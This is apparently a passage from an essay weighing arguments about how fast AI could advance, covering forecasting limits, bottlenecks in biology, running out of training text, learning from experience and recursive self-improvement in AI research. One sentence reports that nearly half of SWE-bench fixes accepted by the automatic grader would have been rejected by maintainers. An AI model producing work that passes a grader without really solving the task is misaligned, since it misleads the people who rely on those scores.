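In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala takes the view that people may be well below the limits of prediction. The scores he gives from Tetlock's forecasting tournaments support this. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the best amateurs scored 0.25 in the first year and the other participants scored 0.37.

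But Sotala also describes research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that people become experts only in fields with stable regularities and quick, clear feedback. Chess players and weather forecasters have both, but people who forecast politics many years ahead have neither, and the experts among them do no better than well-read amateurs. Kahneman and Klein ask readers to imagine that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The 20th century would have gone very differently, and no forecaster could have predicted how. An AI may therefore be able to forecast next year's elections much better than people can, but the next century's wars hardly any better.

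In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei gives a numerical estimate of the possible gain from AI. He asks how much each extra bit of intelligence would help and what else would limit progress. An air force with more pilots than planes gains little from another pilot. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, so a superintelligence might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. The other limits he lists include how fast cells grow, the unpredictability of chaotic systems, legal requirements for clinical trials, and people's reluctance to change their habits.

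Amodei still guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, though he is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if the steps AI can't shorten take up no more than a tenth of the time today, which seems unlikely for a single drug. But laboratories can also run more projects in parallel, so that more finish each year even though each takes as long as before. Amodei relies on this because he thinks most of the important discoveries in biology don't depend on one another.

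He also argues that scientists could have made many of these discoveries years earlier. His example is CRISPR, the bacterial defence system. He says biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. He is only partly right, because some of that time was spent waiting for data and not just for somebody to have the idea. Biologists noticed the repeated DNA in 1987 but didn't know it was involved in defence. In 2005 several groups found that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which they could do only because databases by then held enough virus sequences. In 2007 an experiment on bacteria used in dairy products confirmed that the system defends against viruses.

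Many of Amodei's critics think he is too cautious. One online reader asked why, in principle, experiments would still be needed if the known laws of physics fit on a postcard. Another answered that an AI that could deduce biology from physics would still need to know what a dog is. A better objection is that Amodei can't be sure how long each bottleneck will last. He partly agrees, since he expects AI to eventually find ways around many of them, for example by developing cell tests that replace animal tests. His tenfold figure is therefore a guess about the first decade, not a permanent limit.

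The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan divides the limits on human ability into three kinds. Computation limits people at chess, so a faster machine beats them easily. Writing has an intrinsic limit, presumably because a text can only be so good for its readers. Medical research is limited by knowledge, which nobody can compute. He and Kapoor hold that most tasks, unlike chess, aren't limited by computation.

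The three kinds are useful, but it is hard to tell in advance which one applies. Predicting the shape of a protein looked like a computational problem until AlphaFold solved most of it with data that laboratories had already collected. Other problems that seem to need new knowledge may also have answers in existing records. Nobody has done the count needed to support the claim about "most tasks".

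### Practice and preferences

Kelly and Amodei focus mainly on facts about nature, while Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, focuses on practice. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but he argues that an AI improving itself inside a data centre would get better mainly at the data centre's own tests.

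His reason is that most work leaves behind text about the work but no record of the work itself. Programming is the main exception, because public code is what programmers actually produce. For most other jobs, he writes, training on text is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Learning more from each example wouldn't help if there are no relevant examples. Tests can mislead even in programming. On SWE-bench, a test of how well AI systems fix real software, the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the fixes that the automatic grader accepted.

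Reed doubts that simulation can supply the missing practice. He borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that people reveal what they want by choosing. Until a company offers a product, nobody has data on who will buy it, and even some of the buyers don't know that they will.

Reed warns readers to expect "bombastic claims", and some do go too far. The agent that practised in the Qwen team's invented worlds got better at searching the real web, so simulated practice can build skills that carry over. He also considers an AI that leaves the data centre already superb at learning on the job, but replies that developers couldn't tell which learning method was best without a varied set of real problems. But they already have thousands of games, datasets and programs on which to compare methods. His point about customers is harder to answer, because even an excellent learner has to meet them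 first. Reed's argument doesn't settle how long it would then need, which is the important question for forecasts.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applies Hayek's point to governments. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, he argues that AI won't make central planning work, because planners would still lack the facts they need. Whether two people fall in love, for example, may depend on the weather that morning and on things that happened to them as children. He concedes that an AI that knew everything could in principle predict such things, but in practice nobody can collect the data.

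His main evidence is a contest in which 160 teams used machine learning to predict what would happen to families. The teams had data on children from birth to age nine and predicted six outcomes at age 15. Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020 that the best models explained about 20% of the variation in school grades and in families' material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. They barely beat a simple formula with four inputs. These results are a little better than The Regulatory Review's description of them as only slightly better than chance.

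The contest shows that thousands of survey answers, analysed with the methods of the time, left most of a child's future unexplained. It doesn't show whether the missing information was unmeasured or didn't exist yet when the children were nine. A planner may also need less information than Sunstein's examples suggest. For example, a planner can use the birth rate to help decide how many school places a city needs, without predicting which couples will fall in love.

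### When public text runs out

Language models have learned mostly from text that people wrote, and the supply is finite. The best-known estimate of when it will run out was published in 2024 by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI. They estimated how many web pages Google indexes and how much text a typical page contains, subtracted what developers would filter out, and allowed for training on the same text several times. The result was equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If training sets kept growing as they had, the largest would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

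A rough version of the calculation is easy to repeat. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. At a growth rate of 2.4 times a year, close to the historical trend, a training set reaches 300 trillion tokens after

$$\frac{\ln(300/15)}{\ln 2.4}\approx 3.4\ \text{years}$$

or in late 2027. Alibaba's Qwen3 used about 36 trillion tokens in 2025, exactly 2.4 times as many as Llama 3. But earlier Qwen models had written some of that text.

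In 2022, Epoch expected good text to run out before 2026. It has since moved to a later date, partly because other researchers found that well-filtered web pages are good training material and that repeating the same text up to four times in training does little harm. Since 2024, developers have also put much more effort into reinforcement learning and model-generated text. Running out of public text would therefore no longer stop progress by itself, though generated text adds no new facts unless somebody checks it against the world.

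### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want agents' own experience to replace human text as the main source of AI progress. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that agents will become superhuman by learning mostly from what happens when they act. They write that knowledge taken from human data is fast approaching a limit in mathematics, coding and science (quoted in Crouse, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, 2025). An agent's own experience has no such limit, because a better agent can attempt harder things and learn from the results. Silver and Sutton expect this experience to dwarf the human data that AI systems use today (TechTalks, *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?*, 2025).

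One of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a language a computer can check. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people, then produced about 100 million more by attempting proofs and having the checker mark them. Another is an agent that follows a person's sleep and exercise for months and adjusts its advice.

AlphaProof's attempts need only computing power, so it can make millions of them, but the health agent has to wait for the person to sleep. The agent could learn quickly what usually helps by following a million people at once, but it can't find out in a week what a habit does over ten years. Silver and Sutton's proposal removes the dependence on human writing, but in fields like medicine an AI system would still have to wait for events to happen.

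Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that he and his co-founder consider synthetic data "a big mistake".

### Mathematics and AI research in 2026

If information is the main limit, AI should improve fastest where it needs no new facts about the world. The postscript to *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* ("FOOM" is slang for runaway self-improvement), a 2023 internet forum post, similarly suggests that AI mathematicians could be far beyond human level long before AI scientists are. Software can check a detailed proof quickly, whereas checking a scientific result often takes much longer.

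AI progress in mathematics has since gone much as the post suggested. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard math problems. When it opened in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The answer to such a problem, like the best move in chess, follows from the rules, so it can be found by thought alone.

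AI research depends on experiments, because researchers seldom know whether a new training method works until they train a network with it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to the final training of its products, while the other 90% went to experiments.

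Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. From past data, they estimate that research effort and the efficiency of training methods have grown at about the same rate. They also estimate that the index rises by about 6.5 points whenever efficiency grows by a factor of $e$, or 2.7. For the loop to sustain itself, each point on the index therefore has to make AI research more productive by at least

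$$\frac{1}{6.5}\approx 15\%$$

At exactly that level, training methods that were 10% more efficient would produce an AI good enough to bring about the next 10%.

The real figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, since $4^{1/16}\approx1.09$. A 10% gain in efficiency would then lead to a further gain of about 5.5%, then 3%, and later gains would shrink toward zero.

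These estimates are all very rough. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising. They note that by April 2026 an Anthropic model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. The calculation also doesn't show that experiments are the reason for the shortfall. In a note on the paper, METR (2026), the research organisation where two of its authors work, says that the evidence for any single bottleneck isn't overwhelming and that a long, rapid acceleration remains possible.

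An earlier paper, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), estimates how well thinking can replace experiments in AI research and reaches two opposite results. In the first estimate, researchers' work and computing power replace each other easily, as in the $r=0.5$ column of the table. The second estimate assumes that the most informative experiments get bigger as the leading models do, and there extra thinking achieves almost nothing without extra computing power. Which result is right depends on whether small experiments can reliably predict the results of large ones, and researchers have to find that out by experiment.

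The contrast between mathematics and AI research suggests that information is the limit, but it isn't a clean test. AI experiments usually run inside a computer and involve no patients, weather or customers. They mostly use computing power, as with Wolfram's rule 30, where the rules are known but somebody still has to run the steps. The computing power each trial needs could therefore explain the difference between the two fields, even if there is no shortage of facts about the outside world.

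Fast feedback could also explain the gains in mathematics. An AI can attempt a million problems and have each answer marked immediately, which is very good practice by Kahneman and Klein's standard. Mathematicians also write their work down in full, so Reed would expect AI to do well at mathematics. Developers have put a lot of money into the field, partly because it is easy to score. Results in biology would appear later even if AI were equally good at it, because experiments take months and trials take years.

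Some of the progress may also come from easy problems that nobody had yet tried to solve. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI research agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, the harvest is quick at first and then slows down, however many robots are added. Their model is about AI research, but the same thing could happen in mathematics. FrontierMath is weak evidence against this, because its problems were chosen to be hard. But they were also chosen to have known answers, unlike the open questions of mathematics.

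Fields that have slow feedback or need new facts, but not both, would make a better test. An automated laboratory like PoLARIS gets new facts within minutes. If AI improves there as quickly as it has in mathematics, slow feedback was probably the main obstacle, and faster instruments would remove much of it. Long mathematical arguments that no software can yet check need no new facts, but experts take months to judge them. Slow progress on these would also suggest that feedback is the main obstacle, while fast progress would suggest that information matters more.
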